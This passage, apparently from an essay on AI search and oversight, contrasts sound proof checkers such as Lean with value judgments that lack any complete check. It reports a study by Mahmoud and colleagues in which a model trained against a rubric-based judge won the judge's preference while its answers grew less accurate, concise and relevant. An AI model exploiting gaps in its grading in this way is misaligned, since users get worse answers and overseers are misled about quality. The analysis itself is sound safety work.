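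### Where a sound check makes distant search safe

A search for mathematical proofs can go any distance from the base distribution if an independent check rejects bad proofs, however persuasive they are. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how familiar the proof looks, so an accepted proof that a language model would write once in a billion attempts is as reliable as one from a textbook.

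This is possible because the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. A checker that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent for grading ordinary proofs, but a wide enough search could find the invalid proofs it accepts. Even with a sound checker, the formal statement may differ from what the mathematician meant, and the check covers only the proof, not what an agent did to produce it.

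Value judgments have no such checker. Whether people would approve of a plan on reflection depends on its effects and on how they would weigh those effects, and nobody has a complete set of rules for either. A rubric substitutes criteria that are easier to check, but a plan can meet them all and still be bad.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed this gap even with their stronger training judge. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Grading more reliably against the rubric couldn't correct this, because the rubric left out some of what made an answer good.

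Independent checks can cover parts of many plans. Engineers can calculate whether a proposed bridge will carry its load, and accountants can check whether its budget adds up. A city could search widely for designs that pass a trusted structural test, but keep its decisions about where to build the bridge and whose homes to remove close to plans that people have already judged.
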